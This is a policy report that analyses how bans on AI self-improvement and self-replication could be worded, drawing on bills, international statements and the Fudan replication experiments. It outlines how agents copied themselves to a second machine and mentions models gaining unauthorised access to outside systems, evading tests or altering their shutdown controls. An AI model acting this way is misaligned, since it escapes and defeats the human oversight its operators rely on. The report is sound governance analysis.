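# How to word a ban on AI self-improvement and self-replication: capabilities, behaviours or developer activities

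## What the bans cover and the three ways to word them

A ban on AI self-improvement and self-replication is a proposed legal rule against AI that makes itself more capable, or copies itself, without human control. Scientists, campaigners and legislators have proposed versions in international statements, draft treaties and bills. The versions differ in what they forbid. A capability-based ban applies to a system because of what it can do, even if it has never done it. A behaviour-based ban applies because someone has observed the system doing it. An activity-based ban applies to something a developer does, such as using AI to train the next model. The choice of wording determines what a regulator has to establish and how early it can intervene.

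People who work on these bans agree more readily on the subject than on the wording. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists loss of control over AI among seven areas where participants in an expert meeting wanted firm limits, but the specific limits "do not represent full consensus among participants".

### Self-improvement, recursive self-improvement and self-replication

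For the purposes of a ban, self-improvement means an AI system helping to make itself or a successor model more capable. A successor model is a later model that developers build with the help of an earlier one. Researchers use the term more loosely. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) records its use for a chatbot that revises its own answer, a model that trains on data it generated, an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks) that rewrites its own code, and a system that does AI research by itself. A carelessly worded ban would cover all of these, including the routine case of a chatbot revising its own answer.

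Recursive self-improvement is narrower, because each new version of a system must also be better at producing the next one. *ReSI* (2026) follows the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in distinguishing it from self-modification, which is any change a program makes to itself, even for the worse, and from self-improvement, in which the program gets better but its learning procedure stays the same. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) tests for recursion by asking whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about. An agent that adds notes to its memory under a fixed rule fails this test, however good the notes become, while an agent that rewrites its procedure for proposing and checking its own rewrites passes.

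Recursive self-improvement does not necessarily run away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models it with a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number is roughly how much further gain in research capability each unit of gain produces in the next development cycle, given that the remaining problems get harder. If the number is 0.8, for example, a gain of 100 units leads to 80 more, then 64, and the whole series adds up to 500 before it dies out. If the number is 1.2, the same gain leads to 120 more, then 144, and the gains keep growing. A ban that took effect when the number passed one would directly target runaway self-improvement, but nobody could apply it today. According to the paper, current evaluations measure parts of the loop and do not establish how much improvements in AI's research ability speed up AI development.

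The word "self" is misleading because it suggests a single program editing its own source code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it in a purely structural sense, to mean that AI helps with the research that leads to better AI, which then helps more. The AI can contribute code, designs (including chip layouts) or data that later systems learn from, or many agents can divide the work among themselves. A ban on programs that "modify their own code" would not cover the data or the division of labour. It would also miss much of the coding, since an AI that writes the training code for a different model is not modifying its own code.

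In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe self-improvement as a process that involves AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure. They call the process recursive when the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. An increase in the share of work done by AI does not by itself prove that this is happening. They reserve the phrase "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for a stronger case, in which AI systems do much of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing the improvements with limited human direction.

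At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the loop runs from a model to code and experiments, and then to the next model, with people involved at several points. The company's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged. In one safety project, agents built on Claude designed every experiment and closed 97% of a performance gap; two human researchers had closed about 23% of it in a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" only for the end state, a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". The broader definition in *From AGI to ASI* arguably fits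 what the company already does. If a ban does not define the term, a court will have to choose between the two definitions.

Self-replication is an AI system's creation of a separate, running, working copy of itself. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same definition in their experiments at Fudan University, reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, and gave reasons for its parts. The copy has to start up as a service and respond to instructions, so copying files is not enough. It has to be separate so that it survives if someone shuts down the original. It also needs the same functions as the original, because otherwise it could not copy itself again. A system that installs a different freely available model has therefore not replicated, although Google and OpenAI had used such tasks in their own tests.

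In the Fudan trials, the system had to gain access to a second machine, move its code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) there, install whatever was missing, start the model, and start the agent software around it. The team used models that anyone can download. An agent that depends on a model on OpenAI's servers cannot make a complete copy of itself, because the original and the copy would both stop if OpenAI switched the server off.

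"No human intervention" in the paper's title means that nobody helped the systems along the way, although the researchers had told them to replicate. The international texts do not distinguish permission from help.

### The parts of a prohibition

Laws apply to people and companies. A model cannot pay a fine, so even a ban that seems to address machines has to name a person or company that must comply.

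| Part | What the drafter has to settle |
|---|---|
| Bound parties | Developers only, or also users, cloud providers and governments |
| Forbidden conduct | Training, deploying, operating, releasing, or using AI for a given purpose |
| Trigger | The fact that, once established, brings the ban into force against someone |
| Threshold | How much is too much: any contribution to a successor model, or only a large one |
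| Mental element | Whether the accused must have intended the result, known of it or recklessly disregarded it |
| Proof | Which side must establish the facts, and how firmly |
| Remedy | Fines, prison, an order to pause, deletion of the model |
| Exceptions | Safety tests, licensed research, everyday programming tools |

For example, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by the US legislators Sanders and Casar, forbids any "person or entity" from developing or deploying systems above a set threshold, and provides for up to 20 years in prison. The threshold is set at systems that exhibit "or can easily be modified to exhibit" broadly human-level capabilities.

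The trigger and the threshold are easy to confuse. A ban's trigger might be "using AI to train a successor model", while its threshold determines whether one AI-written script among thousands counts as such use. At a company where AI writes most of the code, the threshold largely determines whether the company has broken the ban. The mental element matters most where the accused may honestly not know the relevant fact, for instance that a model on its servers could copy itself if prompted in the right way.

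A law can also address self-improvement without banning it. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a release from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes a US bill that would have a federal testing centre track how AI systems autonomously research and develop later models. Federal evaluators could request companies' own figures, including estimates of the work AI completes without human review. The bill bans none of this work, but a regulator enforcing a ban would want those figures.

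### Three specimen clauses

The clauses below are examples written for this report, and no legislature has proposed them. They all bind the same party and concern the same two events, so they differ mainly in the verb that determines what is banned.

> A capability-based ban could read: "A developer shall not operate an AI system that **is capable of** creating, without human help, a running copy of itself or a more capable successor model."

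A behaviour-based ban could read, "A developer shall not operate an AI system that **has created**, without human approval, a running copy of itself or a more capable successor model."

An activity-based ban might read, "A developer shall not use an AI system to create a running copy of that system or a more capable successor model."

The form of each clause depends on the verb that states what a prosecutor would have to prove, since every clause opens with "A developer shall not" because a ban has to command somebody. "Is capable of" refers to a property of the system, "has created" to a past event, and "use" to the developer's own conduct. In the same way, road traffic law could ban cars able to reach 250 km/h, ban a car from the road once it has gone that fast, or forbid garages to fit racing engines.

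Among the real drafts, the Sanders and Casar bill defines its ban mainly by what a system can do, the Human Control Over AI Act by what a system has done, and the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by what developers do.

The three specimen wordings give different results when applied to the Fudan experiment. Pan and colleagues told each of 32 AI systems ten times to replicate itself on a test server, and 11 succeeded at least once. Under the capability-based specimen, a developer who operates any of those 11 breaks the law, even if they have never heard of the experiment. The behaviour-based specimen does not apply, because the researchers had approved the copying. The activity-based specimen applies to the researchers, if they count as developers, because they used a system to create a copy of it. Without an exception for safety tests, it would punish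 them for doing research that warned others of the risk.

### Three international texts

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings among scientists, issued its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* in Beijing in March 2024. The statement says that no AI "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The words "be able to" make this a capability-based ban. The next sentence extends it to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", which brings in successor models. Another item in the list uses behaviour-based wording, saying that no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". The limit on cyberattacks is capability-based, again using "able".

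The replication sentence begins with what a model is able to do but ends with a condition about approval, and the two do not fit together. A model that can copy itself with its developer's approval can also do so without it. Approval is given or withheld on a particular occasion, so the condition belongs in a behaviour-based ban. The sentence does make sense if "able" describes the whole system with its safeguards in place. It would then mean that no system should be able to get past the controls that make copying depend on a human decision. On that reading, though, a developer could comply by putting better controls around a model that is fully able to replicate, so the rule is weaker than it first appears.

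"Approval and assistance" is also ambiguous. In the Fudan trials, people ordered the replication but did not help with it, so the 11 systems crossed the line if the wording requires both approval and assistance, but not if either is enough. The sentence also binds no one in particular. The IDAIS scientists addressed this further down by making developers responsible for showing convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, and by calling on governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability.

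Two months later, at the AI Seoul Summit (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed a statement that is often cited alongside the Beijing one but contains no ban. The ministers "recognize" that severe risks could come from a system's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", including through "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". A capability is something a system could do, and a propensity is how readily it does it without being forced to, which is usually judged from behaviour. "Conducted" refers to events that have taken place. The sentence therefore mixes capability-based and behaviour-based language. This is harmless in a description of risks, but someone accused of breaking a ban worded this way would argue for whichever reading the evidence didn't meet.

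The ministers planned to identify thresholds of severe risk and to "define frontier AI model or system capabilities" that could pose such risk, in time for the next summit in France. The plan leaves out propensity, which an earlier paragraph lists among the possible criteria for assessing risk.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. It contains no specific red lines, including on self-replication or self-improvement. One critic objected online that "the central question is what are the lines!" Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the two lead organisers, replied that the call was intentionally broad, and that the exact wording was "pretty finicky" and had to be worked out in a dedicated negotiation. That is a fair defence of a petition, but it leaves the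 wording to diplomats, who will probably start from whatever examples are available.

The organisers give examples in the questions and answers on a web page that also carries the French text of the call, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*. One would prohibit "the development and deployment of AI systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves". It ends with "without explicit human authorization", which could apply to either part of the sentence. If it applies to "replicating", the example is a capability-based ban with the same flaw as the Beijing one. If it applies to "development and deployment", the example is a licensing rule, under which a developer may build such a system after getting permission. The organisers list the example under "AI behaviors", which they explain as "what the AI systems can do", although it prohibits a developer's activity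 and uses a system's capability to define which systems are covered.

The organisers credit the line to a consensus of "high-level Chinese and US Scientists", evidently the IDAIS one. But the scientists' sentence did not include "development and deployment" or "significantly", and it required human assistance as well as approval. A World Economic Forum article (2025) that also refers to the Beijing statement words the idea differently again, saying that systems must not cross boundaries "such as engaging in unauthorized self-replication". In about eighteen months the wording changed from "be able to" to "engaging in" to "development and deployment of systems capable of", and nobody seems to have treated these as different rules. None of the texts includes a mental element, such as intent.

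### Unelicited capability, proof and action before harm

The verb's importance depends on what happens when someone applies the ban, and there are three tests for this.

One question is whether the ban covers an unelicited capability. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, scaffolding (the software that turns a model into an agent) or further training that brings out what a model can do. An unelicited capability is one that a model has, or that someone could easily give it, but that no test has yet brought out. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their flagship models could complete only a few of the subtasks involved in replication. Pan and colleagues then used their own scaffolding to obtain complete copies from models that ranked lower on many public leaderboards. The tasks were not identical, so the results do not flatly contradict each other. Still, a regulator who had relied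 on the earlier tests would have had little reason to look at the weaker models.

The wordings can also be compared by what must be proved, what evidence could prove it, and who bears the burden of proof. A server log may be enough to show that a copy was made on a certain day, but no log can show that a model is unable to copy itself. The IDAIS scientists would have developers demonstrate roughly that inability, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof.

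The remaining test is whether the law can be enforced before harm occurs. A copy that runs on a machine outside its developer's control may be hard to find and harder to remove, and a successor model may already be in use by the time anyone works out how much of it an earlier model built. The ministers at the AI Seoul Summit wanted measures that were both "empirically grounded" and "proactive", but these aims conflict when the best evidence of a danger is the event the ban was meant to prevent.

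## Wording a ban on what a system is able to do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the US Senate), introduced by Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar on 23 September 2026, shows how many decisions go into a capability-based ban. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. But when an interviewer asked Casar in November how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work, he pointed to this bill, Del Schlangen reported in the magazine Reason. Its wording may therefore reappear in the narrower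 bill he wants next.

The bill bans superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six of these, any one of which makes a system illegal. For self-improvement, the precursors matter more than the main definition because they apply before superintelligence exists.

### Naming the ability

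The first precursor on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. The first is more specific than "intelligence" but less specific than "writing training code". It refers to work that companies already organise and pay for, so there is at least something to measure.

The trait in the bill doesn't match what the sponsors say they are aiming at. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains as models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". In the sponsors' release, carried by Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he spoke of "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". In both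 descriptions, AI does the work without people, but the trait in the bill has no such condition. A model that helps a laboratory run three times as many experiments could "greatly accelerate" research even if people choose every experiment and check every result.

The term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the bill, without a definition, as Reason points out. An undefined term does little harm in a statement of purpose, but if a conviction depended on it, a court would have to choose between the broad structural definition and Anthropic's narrow one. The research trait partly avoids that choice by describing the ability in ordinary words. A drafter who does the same might do better to leave out the technical term, since a defendant could use a single mention to argue that Congress meant only the narrow, fully autonomous kind of self-improvement.

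Self-replication needs its own clause, because neither the research trait nor the hacking trait covers a model that copies itself onto a server its operator has legitimately rented. Such a model may be poor at AI research and may not break into any systems. A prosecutor could try to show that copying "could lead to" superintelligence, but it would be much easier to show that a copy started up and worked. The Fudan team's definition would work for this clause, because an engineer can check each part of it.

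The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill instead defines superintelligence by the ability to defeat human authorities. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The US bill's definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Defining superintelligence this way avoids arguments about what intelligence is, and it would include a system that could defeat the authorities through cyberattacks alone. But it leaves out self-improvement, so a model that could do all of a laboratory's research would not be covered if it could not defeat human authorities.

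### Setting the level

After naming the ability, a drafter still has to state how much of it a system must have. A few words can change that threshold considerably, as they do between two of the sponsors' own documents. The summary that Sanders and Casar released in early September sets the threshold at systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their release when they introduced the bill, in the Orlando Advocate version, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". A system that equals a competent professional in law, medicine and programming but fails at most other work arguably meets the first description, but it does not meet the second, because it only equals people and does so in too few fields. Neither document specifies the human in the comparison, who could be an average adult or the best specialist alive.

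The part on disempowerment also changed. The summary included "overthrowing or undermining" the US government, but the later release mentions only overthrowing it. An AI that floods an election with convincing forgeries might undermine a government with no chance of overthrowing it.

The hardest word in the research trait is "automate", because nothing qualifies it. It could mean doing any part of the research process without a person, in which case the AI reviewer that checks code at Anthropic would be enough to make the system behind it illegal. It could also mean doing the whole process, from choosing a question to interpreting the results. The broad reading makes the rest of the phrase almost pointless, since an AI that greatly accelerates research nearly always does so by automating some part of it. Courts usually try to give every word in a statute some effect, which favours the narrow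 reading, but a drafter should settle the question by adding "all of" or "any of".

The phrase "greatly accelerate" is ambiguous because the size of a speedup depends on which work is measured. Suppose coding takes up 40% of the time in a research project, and an AI makes coding ten times faster. Coding now takes 4% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%, so the project finishes in 64% of the original time, and the research is only about 1.6 times faster. A prosecutor would cite the tenfold speedup in coding, and the defence would cite the smaller speedup in research. The bill refers to accelerating "the process", which helps the defence. The baseline matters just as much. If the previous generation of tools had already doubled the pace of research, a new model that adds another 50% is a modest improvement on those tools, but research now runs at three times its original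 speed.

Developers have faced the same problem in their voluntary safety policies, and some of their wording is more exact. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives two ways for a model to cross its highest threshold for self-improvement. The first, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is an ability to perform as an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The second, a lagging indicator, is a measured speed-up: a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. The second test specifies a number and a baseline year, but its threshold is very high, and a company would learn that it had crossed it only after months of running at five times the old speed.

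Anthropic's 2025 policy set one threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company, and a higher one for dramatic acceleration in the rate of progress. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 had one threshold for a model that people had already used to speed up AI progress substantially, and another for a model that could fully automate the work of a research team at a similar cost. A ban based on the Google DeepMind thresholds would therefore cover both how a model has been used and what it is able to do.

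A legislator could borrow from any of these, but should copy the words into the statute. Companies revise their policies, so a law that only referred to "the developer's own threshold" would let the developer change what is banned. The job-based wording also has a weakness that matters more in a criminal law than in a company policy. An entry-level researcher's duties change once AI takes over some of them, so if junior staff come to spend their days supervising AI, a model that does everything they did in 2025 may no longer automate their work.

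### How much modification still counts as "able"

A model is rarely at its best at first, and later elicitation can considerably increase its capabilities. If a ban covered only what a system can currently do, a developer could evade it by leaving out one component and adding it the next day.

The sponsors' early summary dealt with this by including systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden level of ability. That closes the gap, but a prosecution could then depend on the meaning of "easily". Changing a prompt is easy, and connecting a model to a command line takes an afternoon. Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) may cost anywhere from a few hundred dollars to a few million, and a long enough training run will turn almost any model into a different one.

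A drafter can replace "easily" with a limit on effort, such as "with less than 1% of the computing power used to train the system". For a model that cost $500 million to train, that would allow roughly $5 million of further work, enough for a serious attempt. A percentage makes the rule stricter for larger models. A fixed sum is the same for all developers, but it buys more computing each year as prices fall, so an unchanged model could be legal when released and illegal two years later. Either limit is better than "easily", because developers can't be sure how a jury would interpret that word.

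The clause should also specify whose modifications count. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, outsiders can only do what its interface allows, unless they steal the weights. If "can be modified" means modified by anybody, developers of open models carry a much heavier burden, because they are responsible for any capability that a downloader could add. Drafters may intend this, but they should make it explicit in the clause.

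Many developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. If a few hours of fine-tuning can remove the refusals, the model still counts as able under the "easily modified" wording, though stronger safeguards might take it out of the ban. This wording deals fairly well with the ambiguity of "able" in the Beijing statement.

The introduced bill may be less clear on this point than the summary. In Reason, Schlangen describes the ban as covering a system that "displays" one of the traits, but a system can have a capacity that no one has seen it display. A defendant would argue that, read literally, the ban doesn't apply until a test or incident has revealed the ability. That reading would make a capability-based ban somewhat more like a behaviour-based one. The words "could lead to" don't resolve this, because they concern what a trait might cause later, not whether the system has the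 trait now.

An amendment by the US representative Brad Sherman uses looser language and refers to processes that "may possess" listed properties. Unlike "can be modified to", which describes the system itself, "may possess" describes what people know about the system and remains true until someone rules the property out. The less anyone knows about a model, the more firmly the wording applies. That suits a duty to monitor or report, which is meant to increase scrutiny of poorly understood systems, but a criminal ban with this wording would come close to punishing people for being uncertain about what a system can do.

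### The forbidden dealings

According to the sponsors' summaries, nobody may "develop or deploy" superintelligence. The bill goes further for systems with a precursor trait. It bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying one, and it counts internal use as deployment.

Internal use is the most important of these for self-improvement. A company can use a new model to develop its successor months before it sells the model, so a ban on release alone would miss most of the activity it was meant to stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts part of this reasoning. His outline for legislation, published on 30 November 2026, would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

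"Develop" is hard to apply because a system may gain the forbidden ability only late in training, so no system with that ability exists when the company starts the training run. The penalties in the sponsors' summary would also apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban, which could cover a company that tries to build an automated researcher and fails. They would be less likely to apply to a company that tries to build a better coding assistant and accidentally produces an automated researcher, because an attempt normally requires a purpose.

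That company would, however, possess the system. If it runs a test and discovers the ability, it is then holding an illegal system. So is a university that has downloaded the same model, and perhaps the cloud provider that stores it. The bill also expects the new department to "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", but removing an ability takes time, and the people doing it have to hold the model while they work. A possession offence therefore needs a grace period that starts when the holder learns of the ability, during which the holder must report it and stop using the system. Without a grace period, a cautious company's lawyers may advise against running the test.

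The word "fund" extends the ban to investors, who can cut off a project earlier than any inspector could. Funding a system is different from funding a company that makes many systems, and a pension fund with shares in a large technology firm will want to know which of these the law forbids. A drafter could limit the offence to cases where the funder knows the money will pay for a prohibited system.

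### Recklessness and the penalties

The bill applies criminal penalties to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In US criminal law, a person is generally reckless if they are aware of a substantial risk and unjustifiably disregard it. Someone who never suspected that a model had a forbidden ability would not be reckless, but someone who cancelled the remaining tests after seeing strong early results might well be.

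Recklessness is a sensible middle standard for a capability-based ban. Requiring intent would let nearly everyone off, because few developers set out to create a model that can overthrow a government, and those who did would be unlikely to leave written evidence. A rule with no mental element would imprison engineers for abilities that nobody had found. A recklessness standard gives developers who have grounds for suspicion a reason to investigate. It also gives developers a reason to avoid learning anything that would make them suspicious, so it works best alongside a separate duty to test.

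A recklessness standard is less sensible when the banned trait is vague. A developer can be reckless about a fact, such as whether its model finds security holes. It is much harder to be reckless about whether a speed-up counts as "great", because a laboratory could measure the speed-up precisely and still not know whether it was committing a crime.

The penalties make this worse. Individuals face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which fairly reflects how serious they think the danger is. But an inspector can identify the particular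 materials a nuclear weapon needs, whereas two copies of the same model may differ in what they can do because of the software around them.

US courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law if an ordinary person could not tell what it forbids, and they tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Harsh penalties therefore don't make up for loose wording, and they may lead judges to read the ban narrowly. A loose definition does less damage when the consequences are lighter. S. 2938, a Senate bill from 2025, also defines superintelligence by capability, but it would set up a testing and evaluation program to give Congress "empirical data" for oversight, according to the text on congress.wiki. If that definition is too broad, some companies would have to undergo unnecessary testing.

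### Whether the Act already outlaws today's models

Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that the bill would ban systems already in use. He cites the sponsors' September release, in which they state that current models can "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities match precursors listed in the bill, and one is enough for a ban. He accepts that people could dispute whether a doubling in the rate of improvement, such as the one the evaluator METR estimated at Anthropic in November, counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but he notes that "automate" has no such qualifier.

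Politicians describe technology loosely, and a press release isn't a legal finding, so a prosecutor would still have to show that a particular model met the statutory test. If "automate" is read narrowly, today's systems might not have the research trait, since people still set the direction of the research. This argument is much weaker for the hacking trait, because in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The sponsors cited such incidents as reasons for the bill.

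The sponsors could also accept that the ban covers current systems, since someone who believes those systems are already too dangerous will not object to that. Casar said in the release that the bill would "immediately halt" certain dangerous capabilities, including AI that develops new AI.

That answer is coherent, but it fits badly with the rest of the bill, which would pause advanced development until there are rules and then let the department approve systems for deployment. If nearly every frontier model already has a forbidden trait, there is little development left to pause and very few systems could be approved. Either the sponsors expect developers to remove these abilities from future models, which may be difficult when the same skills make a model useful for ordinary programming, or they expected the traits to cover fewer systems than the wording does. The objection to the drafting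 therefore holds, whatever one thinks of the bill's aim. A ban should include a timetable for withdrawing current models if it is meant to cover them, and if it is meant only for later models, it should set a threshold that current models demonstrably fall below.

Schlangen also objects that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done. Every capability-based ban does this, as do many ordinary laws, such as restrictions on explosives. The objection would be decisive only if the link between the ability and the harm were very weak, so it depends on how broad "could lead to" is.

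### Feared outcomes and measurable precursors

A more basic legal objection to definitions such as "able to disempower humanity" or "able to defeat human authorities" is that no court can safely observe the outcome they name. The prosecution would have to rely on experts who extrapolate from smaller tests, and the defence would find experts who draw different conclusions from them. On this argument, a ban should name measurable precursors, such as completing a specified research project without help or gaining control of a test server, and mention the feared outcome only in the preamble.

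S. 5493 lists six traits as precursors to superintelligence, but it also defines a precursor as something that "could lead to" superintelligence, so the ban still depends partly on an outcome that can't be observed. This matters little if the six traits are the only precursors, because the general words then only explain why those traits are listed. But if the traits are examples, a prosecutor could add a seventh, and almost any improvement in reasoning or memory "could lead to" superintelligence eventually. A drafter should make the list exhaustive for criminal purposes and let the department add traits by published regulation, so that developers get notice.

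Developers can work around measurable precursors. If the law names a particular test, a company can train a model to fall just short on it while remaining strong at everything similar. Tests also become outdated, since a research project that seems a good sign of danger one year may be routine for harmless systems two years later. These are good reasons to keep the feared outcome in the statute as a guide, so that the regulator has to choose tests that are relevant to it and replace them when they no longer are. But they don't justify sending someone to prison based on the outcome definition alone.

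A third way to set the line is to compare a system's abilities with the controls on it. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", Casar wrote in reply to Amodei's proposal, as Common Dreams reported. The companies once made similar promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Meta's statement that it would "stop development", and OpenAI's that it would "halt further development", if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely without further safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay deployment in similar circumstances. The sponsors complain that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises.

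The advantage of this idea over fixed levels is that the line moves as safety methods improve, and a powerful system under proven control would stay legal. But the law would have to measure both ability and control, and control is at least as hard to measure. Under the voluntary pledges, the developer made both measurements. A statute could assign them to an outside body, and Amodei's outline goes partway, with independent safety tests and a government power to block models that fail. If the clause also required the developer to show that its controls hold, a model that nobody has managed to evaluate would stay switched off.

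## Wording a ban on what a system has been seen to do

In late September 2026 Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced the Human Control Over AI Act, probably the closest any recent US proposal comes to a behaviour-based ban on self-improvement. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill from a summary Khanna gave CNBC. It would outlaw "models that recursively self-improve", or that alter either their core objectives or the controls people use to contain them and shut them down. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Khanna does not appear to have introduced the bill or published its text by early December, so its wording is known only from conflicting paraphrases.

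### Models that self-improve

"Models that recursively self-improve" could mean models that have done so or models that can. The simple present is ambiguous in this way whenever it describes a kind of thing. A rule against "dogs that bite" might cover only dogs that have bitten someone, or any dog inclined to bite.

Stan's paraphrase leans towards the first reading, because its verbs name things that models do. Common Dreams described the same ban as applying to AI that is "capable of improving itself", which would make it capability-based. Khanna had also referred to ability on television the day before the announcement, when he called the technology "AI that can train itself", according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. An agency that "approves the activity", however, sounds like it licenses developers' work. The same idea therefore appeared in all three forms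 within about three days.

Suppose a company has a model that could run a whole research cycle by itself if someone connected it to the right tools, but nobody has connected it. The model is legal if the ban covers only what a system has done, and illegal if it also covers what a system could do. A criminal court would probably choose the first reading, because it favours the defendant.

A ban on what a system has been seen to do would defeat Khanna's stated purpose. He told NBC that nobody can build such a system yet and that "we shouldn't get to the point where we actually are doing it". Such a ban would take effect only once a model had improved itself, which is the point he wants to avoid reaching. To achieve his aim, the ban would need wording based on capabilities or developer activities. A drafter could make the choice between capability and behaviour clear by writing "is able to improve"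 or "has improved".

The paraphrases also differ in using "or" or "and". Stan lists self-improvement "or" changes to objectives and controls, so either is enough for the ban to apply. Common Dreams lists a system improving itself "and" modifying its objectives, which would exempt a system that became far more capable while keeping the goals its developer gave it.

### Choosing the event

Behaviour-based wording suits self-replication because replication ends in an event that can be dated, when the copy starts up and answers a request. The drafter mainly has to avoid covering ordinary computing. AI agents often start other agents to share a task, and a clause against any system that "creates a copy of itself" might cover that. Requiring the copy to keep running after the original is shut down, as the Fudan team did, would exclude agents that all depend on the developer's servers.

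Self-improvement can't be observed at a single moment. Suppose a model writes training code in March, the developer uses the code to train a successor in May, and tests in August show that the successor is better. A ban on systems that have "created a more capable successor" can hardly apply before August, because until then nobody knows whether the successor is more capable. Adding the word "recursively" would delay the ban further, because there may be no clear evidence that the successor is also better at producing the next model until that next model exists.

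Behaviour-based wording can also ban the wrong system. A ban on operating "a system that has created a successor" would take the older, weaker model out of service and leave its successor running, because the successor has not created anything yet. A ban on systems that have copied themselves would miss the copies for the same reason. The clause should therefore extend to "any system so created". It should also cover later versions built from the same weights. Otherwise, a developer could fine-tune the model slightly and argue that the new version has never done what the ban describes.

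### Instructions and approval

Stan's summary describes models making changes "on their own", and Common Dreams uses the phrase "without human input". Both phrases exclude a model that copies itself because somebody told it to, and both cover one that copies itself for reasons its task doesn't explain. They are harder to apply when a person gives an agent a task and the agent copies itself to help finish it. Unwanted replication would most plausibly happen this way, since people usually give agents a goal and let them work out the steps. A clause should depend on whether a person instructed the copying, not just the task, because somebody has nearly always instructed the task.

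If the ban leaves out instructed acts, a user could deliberately tell a model to spread across rented servers without triggering it, even though the copies would be just as hard to remove as those made without instruction. A separate activity-based offence aimed at the user could cover this case.

"Without human approval" needs even more work, because it leaves open who approves, when, and what they approve. An employee who lets an agent run any command on a server has, on a loose reading, approved everything it does there. At a company where an AI reviewer checks code before it is merged, the approval may not come from a human. Human approval also means little if one engineer clicks through 500 changes a day. A drafter could require that a named person approved the specific act beforehand, knowing what it was. That is workable for replication, which should be rare, but self-improvement consists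 of thousands of small changes, so it would make more sense to require approval at a few fixed points, such as the start of a large training run.

Khanna's agency would solve part of this problem, because a regulator's approval is a dated document with stated conditions, while a company's approval may be a message in a chat channel. Requiring a regulator's approval is also much stricter than requiring the "explicit human approval" of the Beijing statement, which a developer's own staff could give.

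### Who answers for the act

The criminal penalties in Khanna's summary would apply to what people do, not directly to model behaviour. According to Stan, they would cover employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. The summary leaves open what happens to a company whose model alters its own shutdown controls even though every employee followed the rules.

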